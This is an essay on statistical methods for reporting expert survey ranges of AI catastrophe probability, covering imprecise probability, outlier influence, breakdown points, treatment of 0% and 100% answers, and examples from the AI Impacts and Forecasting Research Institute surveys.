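# Keeping single outliers from setting the range of expert AI catastrophe probabilities

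## Expert probabilities as a set, and the range the set reports

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often ask experts how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control over the future. Those who publish the surveys typically summarize the answers as an average, a median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or a range from lowest to highest. The range has the advantage of covering every answer, but its ends depend on only two people, and surveys of this kind have returned answers from 0% to 100%.

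The example panel is an invented group of 20 experts whose answers, in percent, are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 70 and 99. The median is 10% and the mean is 17.8%. Fifteen of the 20 experts answered 20% or less, but the raw range, which is the interval from the lowest of all the answers to the highest, runs from 0% to 99%. One expert sets the top of that range. That expert is an outlier, someone whose answer is far from most of the panel's answers, whether by mistake or out of sincere conviction.

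It helps to understand what such a range represents before trying to repair it. Statisticians and philosophers have a theory of such ranges, called imprecise probability.

### From a list of answers to an interval

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every outcome under consideration, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, one number determines the whole distribution, since an expert who gives catastrophe a 10% probability must give its absence 90%. A credal set is a set of probability distributions used together to represent uncertain or divided opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a "credal committee", in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents a state of belief. In a panel of experts, the committee members are real people, and each distribution is one expert's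 opinion.

There are two usual ways to build the set. The simpler one includes only the experts' own distributions. The other includes their convex hull, which is every weighted average of those distributions with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose three experts answer 2%, 10% and 40%. The plain set assigns the event just those three probabilities. A member of the hull assigns it

2w₁ + 10w₂ + 40w₃ percent, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

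A weighted average of the experts' answers can't be below the lowest, 2%, or above the highest, 40%, but it can take any value in between. Putting half the weight on the lowest answer and half on the highest gives 21%. Any value x between 2 and 40 results from giving the highest answer weight (x − 2)/38, the lowest the rest, and the middle one none. So the hull is the interval from 2% to 40%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove more generally that, for any number of experts and any single event, the probabilities in the hull are exactly the weighted averages of the individual answers about that event.

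The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (For infinite sets, the definition uses the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) For the three experts these are 2% and 40%, whether we use the plain set or the hull. An event's upper probability and the lower probability of its opposite always add up to 100%. The three experts give "no catastrophe" 98%, 90% and 60%, so its lower probability is 60%, which is 100% minus the 40% upper probability of catastrophe.

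The statistician Peter Walley called the distance between the bounds, here 38 percentage points, the degree of imprecision for the event. Karlsson, Johansson and Andler (2009) use this measure in *On the Behavior of the Robust Bayesian Combination Operator* and point out that a convex credal set can be reconstructed from its extreme points, the members that are not weighted averages of other members. This is useful for computation but a problem for anyone worried about outliers, because with a single event the extreme points are the lowest and highest answers. The interval would be the same if the expert at 10% had said 3% or 39%, or if seventeen more experts had joined her at 10%.

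This is because a set doesn't record how many experts gave each probability. Four people in the example panel said 10%, but the set contains 10% only once. Any method that depends on how many experts gave an answer has to use the original list of answers.

Theorists disagree about whether to use the plain set or the hull. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea, wanted to include the averages because they have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and a group that has suspended judgement between two views should not exclude the compromises. The objection to including them arises when there are two events. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, imagine two meteorologists. One gives rain tomorrow 0.40 and heads on a biased coin 0.2, the other gives them 0.55 and 0.6, and both hold that the coin has nothing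 to do with the weather. Their probabilities for heads and rain together are therefore 0.08 and 0.33, which average to 0.205. But their averages for rain and heads separately are 0.475 and 0.4, and the product of those is 0.19. The averaged forecast therefore implies a connection between the coin and the rain that neither meteorologist believes in, and the hull contains many such averages. This would matter for a survey that asked about several linked events, but it makes no difference to the bounds on one event.

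### Why anyone would report a set

Three experts who answer 2%, 10% and 40% have an average of 17.3%, and so do three who answer 17%, 17% and 18%. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell a panel in near agreement from one whose members differ by a factor of 20, though the two call for different attitudes. The intervals, 2% to 40% and 17% to 18%, show the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to averaging in general for the same reason, that the single distribution it produces does not represent the disagreement among the experts.

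Stewart and Ojea Quintana make a more ambitious argument, which starts from Levi's distinction between the consensus a group may reach at the end of an inquiry and the consensus it needs at the start. At the start, people who disagree can keep the beliefs they share and suspend judgement on the rest, so that nobody begs the question against anybody else. For probabilities, that means ruling out only what everyone rules out. If no expert puts the event below 2%, they can all accept that its probability is not below 2%. A figure of 17.3% is not common ground, since none of the three experts believes it and no evidence has singled it out. On this view, a single averaged number can be a compromise, but it cannot be shared agreement unless everyone agreed already. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also argue formally from three requirements that seem reasonable: a pool should return the common opinion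 when all opinions are identical; the pooled probability of an event should not depend on which other events are on the agenda; and it should make no difference whether experts who agree on the force of some evidence update on it before or after pooling. None of the standard averaging methods (linear, geometric or multiplicative) meets all three requirements, but the convex hull does.

Under a rule of shared agreement, a claim counts as settled only if every expert accepts it, so any one expert can veto it. Here, 19 experts accept that the probability is no higher than 70%. The expert at 99% rejects that claim, which removes it from the common ground even though she hasn't persuaded the others to adopt her estimate.

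The decision theorist Robert Nau objected to this kind of pooling on nearly these grounds. The union of opinions can only grow as more are added, and it reflects the least informative among them, whereas a bigger panel should at least sometimes give a more precise answer. The union also cannot give more weight to a better-informed expert. Destercke and Antoine, who work on merging the outputs of computer classifiers, write in *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets* that unions under strong conflict are "often too imprecise to be really useful". In their experiment on a seven-class data set, a simple vote among ten decision trees picked the right class 88% of the time. When they instead joined up to five groups of mutually consistent trees by union and allowed the prediction to name several classes, the prediction included the right class 98% of the time. After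 a discount for naming several classes, the score fell to 64%.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that we should expect widening when we look for common ground, because the more people we ask, the less they will all agree on. They say that uncertainty should shrink through inquiry, and that pooling is not inquiry. I have no objection to this as a defence of consensus at the start of a joint project.

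Readers of a published survey, however, mostly want to know what the experts think, or what they themselves ought to think, rather than start a joint inquiry with the respondents.

### A record of answers, or a guide to belief

Those two wants correspond to two readings of the same interval. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, following the philosopher Carl Wagner, list several things a pooled opinion can mean. One is a rough summary of the individuals' current probabilities, and another is the opinion that an outside decision maker adopts after hearing the experts.

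As a record of what 20 people answered, "0% to 99%" is correct. Its only problem is that it describes the panel poorly, much as "between 1.2 and 2.1 metres" poorly describes the heights in a crowd. Trimming suits this reading because it drops a fixed share of answers from each end and the result still records what the middle of the panel answered. Nobody has to show that the people at the ends were wrong.

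Read as a guide to belief, the interval makes a much stronger claim: that every probability inside it is one a reasonable reader could hold on the evidence, and that those outside are not. Elkin and Wheeler defend a version of this for epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal competence. Consider a ticket that pays one euro if it rains. The meteorologist at 0.40 will pay up to 40 cents for it, and her colleague at 0.55 will pay up to 55. When the colleague learns that an equal thinks 55 cents too dear, he has a reason to lower his buying price to 40. By the same reasoning she should refuse to sell for less than 55. Both end up with a lower probability of 0.40 and an upper probability of 0.55, and both are less certain than they were. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so for that event the prices are only a way of thinking.)

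The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the experts are peers. Elkin and Wheeler themselves say that when nine out of ten agree and one does not, it may be sensible for the one to join the nine. The distribution of opinions is evidence about who is wrong, and the two bounds omit it.

It is also uncertain whether a reader's belief should stay inside the experts' range. Elkin and Wheeler say it should, at least among peers. Karlsson and colleagues study a different situation, in which two sources have independent evidence and start with no preference between the possibilities. If one source gives a hypothesis 0.7 and the other gives it 0.8, the combined probability in their example is about 0.95, higher than either. Which position applies depends on how much evidence the experts share. Experts on AI catastrophe have presumably read many of the same papers and argued with many of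 the same people, so they share much of their evidence, though not all of it. Even if all 20 experts had said 10%, so that the set contained only that value, a cautious reader could still doubt that the probability is known so exactly.

Trimming the highest and lowest answers is an odd way to set a range meant to guide belief, because a rare answer can be right. An ε-contamination class fits that purpose better. It starts from a central estimate and gives a limited, stated amount of weight to other distributions, so its width depends on how much the reader trusts the central estimate. However, its bounds may not match any respondent's answer, so publishing them as the range of expert opinion would be misleading. Readers can make the reverse mistake with trimmed bounds if they assume that answers outside the middle 80% are unreasonable.

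### Odds, and the range that excludes nothing

Percentage points are a poor measure of the distance between probabilities near 0% or 100%, because a small gap there can be a large difference in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is even odds. The two highest answers in the example panel, 70% and 99%, are 29 points apart, but their odds are about 2.3 and 99, which differ by a factor of about 42. The odds for 10% and 39%, also 29 points apart, differ by a factor of less than six. At the low end, 0.1% and 1% look almost identical on a chart, but their odds differ by a factor of about ten. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and 100% has no finite odds.

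A range from 0% to 100% is vacuous, since the probability of every event falls within it. It can represent complete ignorance, but ordinary Bayesian updating cannot narrow it, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as belief inertia. The example panel's range is one percentage point short of vacuous. One more respondent who answered 100% would make up the difference, even though three quarters of the original panel put the probability at 20% or lower.

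The task is to compute a range that reflects the panel, including its real disagreement, but that no single respondent can determine.

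## Measuring how much one respondent moves the range

The most direct way to measure one respondent's influence on a range is to leave out her answer and recompute the range. Doing this for each respondent in turn is called a leave-one-out check. For the example panel, this produces 20 new ranges, each computed from 19 answers.

### Leaving one answer out

Leaving out the expert at 99% lowers the top of the range to 70%, and leaving out the expert at 0% raises the bottom to 0.1%. Leaving out any of the other 18 doesn't change the range. Each bound moves by the gap between the outermost answer and the next one in, so the two lowest and two highest answers are enough to work this out without computing all 20 ranges.

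Every answer affects the mean, but none changes it as much as the 99% answer changes the top of the range. The mean of 17.8% falls to 13.6% without the 99% answer and rises to 18.8% without the 0% answer. The median stays at 10% whichever answer is removed, because the four answers of 10% are in the middle when the answers are sorted.

The check misses outliers that come in pairs. Suppose the expert at 70% had also said 99%. Leaving out either of the two would keep the top at 99%, so an analyst might conclude that no single respondent matters much, even though two of the 20 people put the bound 59 points above everyone else. Analysts can detect this problem, which statisticians call masking, by leaving out two answers at a time, then three, and seeing how far the bound moves. With the example panel's original answers, removing the highest ones in turn lowers the top from 99% to 70%, 40%,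 30% and then 25%. The first two drops are about 30 points each and the next two are 10 and 5, so the top two answers stand apart from the rest.

### Why the low end needs odds

Leaving out the 0% answer raised the bottom of the range by 0.1 percentage points, while leaving out the highest answer lowered the top by 29. The low outlier looks harmless only because the change is measured in percentage points.

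Suppose the lowest expert had answered 0.001% instead of 0%. Leaving her out would raise the bottom of the range to 0.1%. That change is too small to see on a percentage scale, but it multiplies the odds by 100. Leaving out the highest expert would lower the top from 99% to 70%, which divides the odds by only 42. Measured in odds, the range would depend more on the most optimistic expert than on the most pessimistic one.

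The factor of 100 matters to anyone who relies on the lower bound. A regulator might tolerate a technology only if its risk of catastrophe is below 0.01%. If the lower bound is 0.1%, every expert puts the risk at ten times that limit or more. If it is 0.001%, at least one expert puts the risk at a tenth of the limit. The ratio between two odds also measures how strong the evidence must be to move someone from one to the other. Moving someone from 0.001% to 0.1% takes evidence that is about 100 times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't, while moving someone from 10% to 40% takes evidence that is six times as probable.

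Percentage points are still the right unit for expected losses, since a planner who multiplies probabilities by harm cares much more about a 29-point change than a 0.1-point change. It makes sense to compute the leave-one-out change in both units.

A logarithmic chart, on which equal distances represent equal factors, makes small probabilities easier to compare, but its axis has to end somewhere above zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses such a chart to compare AI researchers' answers with those of language models. It plots every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis, so 0.1%, 0.001% and 0% appear at the same point. In the example panel, the lowest answer is 0%. Its odds are zero, so no finite factor separates it from 0.1%, and the check in odds gives no usable result there until someone decides what that respondent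 meant.

### What any one answer could do

A leave-one-out check measures the influence of the answers people actually gave. By that measure, the expert who answered 3% has no influence on the range. But she could raise the top of the range to 100% by changing her answer to 100%, and so could any of her 19 colleagues.

The breakdown point measures this potential influence. It is the smallest share of answers that, if changed at will, can push a summary as far as it can go. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea around 1970, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite lists of numbers in 1983. For a list of n answers, their breakdown point is m/n, where m is the smallest number of answers that can push the summary to its limit when replaced with arbitrary values.

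The adversary can raise the maximum to 100% or lower the minimum to 0% by replacing a single answer. Both statistics therefore have a breakdown point of 1/n, which is 5% for a panel of 20 and 0.5% for a panel of 200. This is the lowest breakdown point possible for any summary that depends on the answers.

The median is much harder to move, with a breakdown point of one half. To bring the example panel's median to 0%, the adversary has to change ten of the 20 answers to 0%. One answer is already 0%, so this makes 11 zeros, and both middle answers are then 0%.

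The textbook breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, the same as for the maximum, but this assumes that measurements can be arbitrarily large. For example, one height mistyped as 17 kilometres makes the average height of a class meaningless. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so changing one answer out of 20 moves the mean by at most five percentage points, and raising the mean to 100% would require changing every answer.

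Some forecasters combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which removes that protection. This method multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root, so a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, even if every other answer is high. The example panel includes one 0%, so its pooled probability is zero. Adding an expert who answered 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds, would make it undefined.

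The table shows how far one person can move each summary of the example panel, first by leaving and then by changing her answer.

| Summary | Value | With any one answer left out | With any one answer changed at will | Changes needed to reach 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the raw range | 0% | 0% to 0.1% | 0% to 0.1% | none, already at 0% |
| Top of the raw range | 99% | 70% to 99% | 70% to 100% | 1 |
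| Mean of the percentages | 17.8% | 13.6% to 18.8% | 12.9% to 22.8% | 19 |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 7.5% to 10% | 10 |

A statistic with a high breakdown point can still move a lot when a few answers change. If the experts at 25% and 30% both changed their answers to 0%, the median would halve, from 10% to 5%, while the mean would fall only from 17.8% to 15.1%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers move across it.

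For the bounds of a range, though, the worst case matters most, and a breakdown point of 1/n gets worse as the panel grows. To keep any single respondent from determining the range, an analyst needs bounds whose breakdown point stays well above 1/n.

### Larger panels, wider ranges

A new respondent's answer widens the raw range if it falls outside that range and otherwise leaves the range unchanged, so no new answer can narrow it.

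To see how quickly it widens, suppose that 2% of all experts in a field would answer 99% or more, and that a survey team picks its panel at random. Each panellist has a 98% chance of not belonging to that group. The chance that none of n panellists belongs to it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

For a panel of 20 this is 33%. It passes one half at 35 panellists, and for a panel of 200 it is 98%.

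The same reasoning covers both ends at once. Suppose another 2% of experts would answer 0%. The chance that a panel includes someone from each group is

1 − 2 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.96ⁿ.

We subtract from 1 the chance of missing the first group and the chance of missing the second, then add back the chance of missing both, because it was subtracted twice. The chance that a panel includes at least one member of each group is 11% for a panel of 20 and 97% for a panel of 200.

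If two teams surveyed the same field in the same month, the team with 200 respondents would therefore almost certainly report a range of 0% to 99% or more, while the team with 20 would probably report a narrower one. The larger survey would have ten times as much data but give a less informative range. Someone who read the smaller survey and then the larger one might think that expert opinion had become more polarised. Robert Nau's complaint that unions of opinion only grow as a panel gets bigger applies fully to these ranges.

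The sampling error of a mean, by contrast, shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a panel ten times as large has about a third of the error. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the confidence interval around their combined forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task was narrower in their 2023 survey than in their 2022 one. They attribute this to the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". An interval can therefore widen or narrow as more people are asked, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

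### The AI Impacts surveys

Those two surveys belong to a series that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The web page for the project's latest paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Because these numbers differ so much, differences in the raw range between rounds would partly reflect sample size.

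AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sought responses from people who had published the year before in any of six venues, five conferences and one journal. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. In a pilot, it offered payment to one group of 1,003 people but not to another group of the same size, and after comparing response rates it decided to offer every participant $50. Of the 18,459 addresses that worked, 2,778 produced a response, a rate of 15%. Each participant saw only a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers to any one question is usually much smaller than 2,778.

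In its general question on catastrophe, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts also put two variants to other participants. For catastrophe from a human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. For the general question limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

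Kauk reports from the same data that answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. The raw range is therefore uninformative, even though 1,321 researchers answered.

The survey estimates the average answer quite well, even though its raw range excludes nothing. Kauk gives the standard deviation of the answers as 23 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the mean, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 17.4%. This interval accounts for sampling error among researchers willing to respond, but not for any difference between them and the 85% who didn't. No single respondent could have moved the mean by more than 0.08 points.

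A leave-one-out check would probably not have flagged a problem with this range. The lowest 5% of answers, from some 66 people, were at or near 0%, so removing any one of them would almost certainly leave the lower bound unchanged. This is masking on a large scale. In the example panel, only one person sits at each end, so an analyst can identify both by removing respondents one at a time. In a survey of this size, small minorities at both ends are nearly certain to turn up, so the raw range can be useless even though no individual is responsible for it. Anyone checking a large survey should therefore ask what share of respondents would have to be removed to move each bound, as well as whether removing one person would move it.

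AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Answers to the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

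The median for the general question thus doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the next round, while the mean rose by only 2.1 points. The doubling could have come from a fairly small shift of opinion near the middle. In 2023, fewer than half of the respondents had answered 10% or more. Once that share passes one half, the median moves up to the next popular round number, as it did in the example panel when two experts changed sides.

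Portfolio doesn't give the lowest or highest answer for this round, but with a panel this large, the raw range very likely runs from 0% to 100%. If only one researcher in 200 would answer 0% and only one in 200 would answer 100%, the formula for two groups gives a 99.9% chance that 1,489 randomly chosen respondents include at least one of each. In the 2023 round, about 5% of answers were at or near 0%, ten times the rate assumed here.

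## Deciding what to do with answers near zero or certainty

An expert who answers 0% may believe that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, may have rounded down from a chance like one in a million, or may have misread the question. An analyst should treat these cases differently but cannot tell them apart from the number alone, so it is worth finding out what the experts meant before applying any formula to their extreme answers.

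### What an extreme answer can mean

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding a small probability to 0 | All the respondent's answers are whole numbers | Offer a finer or logarithmic scale, or record "below 0.1%" |
| Misreading the question or the unit | The answer contradicts her other answers | Ask again |
| A different event or time horizon | Her comments mention another outcome or date | Restate the event and the date, then ask again |
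| Protest against the question | The same number in every field, or a comment objecting to the survey | Let her decline to answer |
| Wish to move the published range | The number doesn't fit the reasons she gives | Ask for reasons, and publish a summary that one answer cannot move |
| Sincere conviction | Consistent answers, with reasons to match | Keep the answer |

Rounding is probably common. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% entries stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels she ought to enter a whole number has to choose 0 or 1. Grace adds, correctly, that this doesn't affect the median and hardly affects the mean, but it can completely change the bottom of a range.

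A finer scale lets people enter small numbers, but it may also change their answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had to answer in the form "1-in-X" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts objects that this effect has been found only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. A survey team could give the finer scale to a random half of its panel and report both sets of answers.

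Unit errors are easy to overlook. The answers of 0.1% and 0.5% in the example panel might come from people who typed 0.1 and 0.5, meaning 10% and 50%, into a form that required percentages. The 99% might be one expert's probability that humanity will survive, in which case her answer to the actual question is 1% and the top of the range falls to 70%.

Grace and colleagues suspected that participants had misread one part of their survey, because it drew many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. That part asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding. Elsewhere in the survey, 196 participants rated a milestone less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers. A consistency rule like this catches errors anywhere on the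 scale, so it doesn't single out unusual opinions.

Some extreme answers are reasonable answers to a different question. The AI Impacts question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents commented on risks other than extinction. An expert who counts only the death of every human might say 0.1%, while one who also counts a permanent loss of political control might say 70%. Answers also depend on what a question tells respondents to assume. In another question, AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. A researcher who is sure that such machines will never exist could give a high probability of disaster there and 0% on the general question without contradicting herself.

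A protest answer usually comes from someone who rejects the whole exercise. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such probabilities "a hunch with a percent sign". A researcher who agrees with her might type 0 to get past a form that requires a number. A button for declining to answer would prevent this. Participants in the AI Impacts survey could skip every question except the one about the long-run effect on humanity.

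There is little direct evidence on whether people distort their answers to move the result. In 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers who didn't want to take the survey to explain why. Of the 12 who did, two said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. So some researchers consider the effects of publishing these results, although these two declined to take part rather than distort their answers. Anyone who did exaggerate would have more effect on a published range than on a median. In the example panel, no single exaggerated answer can raise the median.

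Following up only with respondents who gave extreme answers can introduce bias. The analyst will find only the mistakes that made answers too extreme, so her corrections will nearly always narrow the range. She should also ask some respondents with less extreme answers the same question, because someone who typed 5% may have meant 95%, and she would only find out by asking.

### Zeros, and the numbers analysts put in their place

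Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered exactly 0% to the extinction questions, but we can estimate limits from the interquartile ranges. An interquartile range is the gap between the lower quartile, a quarter of the way up the sorted answers, and the upper quartile, three quarters of the way up. On the general question, it was 19 percentage points. People favour round numbers, so the quartiles were probably 1% and 20% rather than 0% and 19%. If so, no more than about a quarter of the 1,321 respondents answered 0%. For the version limited to the next 100 years, the range was 19.9 points, which suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%. In that case, at least 160 or so of the 655 people who got this version would have answered 0.1% or less.

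Answers to the question about the long-run effect on humanity also put an upper limit on the share of zeros. Participants divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report that 64% gave some probability to both extremes, so at most 36% gave zero to the bad one.

Anyone who needs the exact number can count it in the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has put online. The limits are enough to show that a group of people gave this survey's lowest answers, at least if we count answers near zero as well as those at exactly zero.

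In the example panel, only one person answered 0%. Analysts often replace a zero with a small positive number, called a floor, because a zero breaks any calculation that uses odds and no evidence can ever raise it. Raising the floor from 0.01% to 0.1% changes the panel's range from 0.01%–99% to 0.1%–99%. The analyst's choice alone therefore changes the odds at the bottom by a factor of ten. With the higher floor, a regulator whose limit is 0.01% would wrongly conclude that every expert puts the risk above that limit.

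The floor also affects the geometric mean of the odds, which was zero for the original panel. It corresponds to a probability of 6.7% with the lower floor and 7.5% with the higher one. The ordinary mean moves by at most 0.005 percentage points.

Recording an answer of 0 as "below 0.1%" avoids inventing a number. The range then runs from "below 0.1%" to 99%, which is less tidy but correct if the respondent was rounding. The analyst should choose the cutoff before she sees any answers, based on how fine the form's scale is. If the form accepted only whole percentages, a 0 might mean anything below 0.5%. An answer of 100% should be handled the same way, so with a 0.1% cutoff it would be recorded as "above 99.9%".

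Some cleaning rules that work well for averages fail for ranges. Grace and colleagues changed an answer of "<20" to 20. If the lowest answer were "<0.1", the same rule would change it to 0.1 and hide that the respondent's estimate was lower. When participants wrote that a milestone would "never" arrive, the team entered 100,000,000 years. They found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis, but it would have determined the maximum of a range.

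### Extreme answers that survive months of argument

After ruling out slips and misreadings, an analyst may still suspect that an expert who gives 0.1% when many of her colleagues give 10% hasn't thought much about the question. The Forecasting Research Institute examined a version of this suspicion in April and May 2023.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and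 looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The ratio between their odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Argument accounts for only part of that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

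The groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues take this, together with the hours spent, as moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from a lack of engagement. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, too, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Scholars who collaborate with their opponents in other projects don't reliably change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the responses were that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

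The event and the time horizon explain much of the gap. In this study, a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in either case beginning before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's 40%, which differ in odds by a factor of only about 1.6. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Rounding the sceptics' 0.12% to 0% would badly misrepresent them, because many called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

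This is a good reason not to treat a very low answer as careless just because it is low. The study is less informative about the far ends of the scale, since the sceptics' median was 0.1% rather than 0% and the concerned group's was far below 99%. The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed. Survey respondents put in much less work than these participants. Grace and colleagues estimate that theirs took a median of 16 minutes to answer all the questions. An answer given under those conditions may well be a quick guess, whether it is 0% or 10%.

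### Whether to drop sincere dissent

An analyst who drops an answer because it is far from the others is assuming that the majority is roughly right, which is what she wanted the panel to help her find out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress on the 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Throwing out the highest forecasts of progress as outliers would have made that error worse. When the question is about catastrophe, the discarded answer might be a correct warning, and ignoring it could do enormous harm.

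Rules that identify outliers by their value are also more arbitrary than they look. A common one removes any answer more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the quartiles. In the example panel the quartiles are 1.5% and 22.5%, so the upper limit is 54%, and the rule removes both 70% and 99%. The lower limit is below zero, so the rule can't remove any low answers.

Applying the same rule to the logarithms of the odds instead of percentages changes which answers count as outliers. The limits become about 0.016% and 96%, so the rule now keeps the 70% answer. It removes the 0% answer if the analyst replaced it with a floor of 0.01%, but keeps it if the floor was 0.1%.

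The opposing argument is that a range one person can set describes that person's view rather than the group's. Shendruk gives an example from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. In nearly every group, estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%, while the highest group median was 4.75%. A reader who saw only the ranges couldn't tell where most of the forecasters stood or that the groups differed. Keeping every answer in the range doesn't serve dissenters very well either, because the range is the same whether one person or thirty answered 75%.

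Shendruk would go further and distrust all the numbers, since combining baseless guesses only produces another baseless guess. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to drop outliers, because if nobody's answer rests on evidence, the 99% is no more baseless than the 10%.

I think both arguments are sound and conflict less than they seem to. An analyst can keep the 99% in the data and publish it with the other 19 answers, while reporting a range whose top doesn't depend on it alone. She shouldn't delete it and present the remaining 19 answers as the whole panel.

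### Judging experts by their record

She could also exclude experts, or give them less weight, for reasons unrelated to their answers about catastrophe. The best-known method of this kind is Cooke's classical model, which scores experts on questions whose answers the researcher knows but the experts don't. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) explains the procedure and tests its stability on 49 studies.

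For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. For the share of unvaccinated children in Europe, she might say 0.5%, 2.5% and 7%. Her three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true values should fall into these intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares actually observed over M questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between them is

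2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the expert's by chance, so a low score suggests poor calibration. The researcher multiplies it by a second score, which is higher for narrower intervals, and weights the experts in proportion to the product. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

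A range depends only on which answers the cutoff leaves in, so giving an answer less weight doesn't change the range unless the weight is zero. If the expert at 99% counted for a tenth as much as each of her colleagues, the panel's mean would fall from 17.8% to 14.0%, but the top of the range would still be 99%.

Whether an expert passes the cutoff can also depend on a single test question. Suppose the expert at 99% answers ten questions, and two, three, three and two of the true values fall into her four intervals, in that order. Her calibration score is 0.10. If one of the values in the second interval had fallen into the first, her score would have been 0.014. With a cutoff of 0.05, she passes in the first case and the top of the range is 99%, but she fails in the second and it is 70%. Longer tests can help. De Nooy found that some versions of the model became more stable with more questions,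 and all of them did with more experts.

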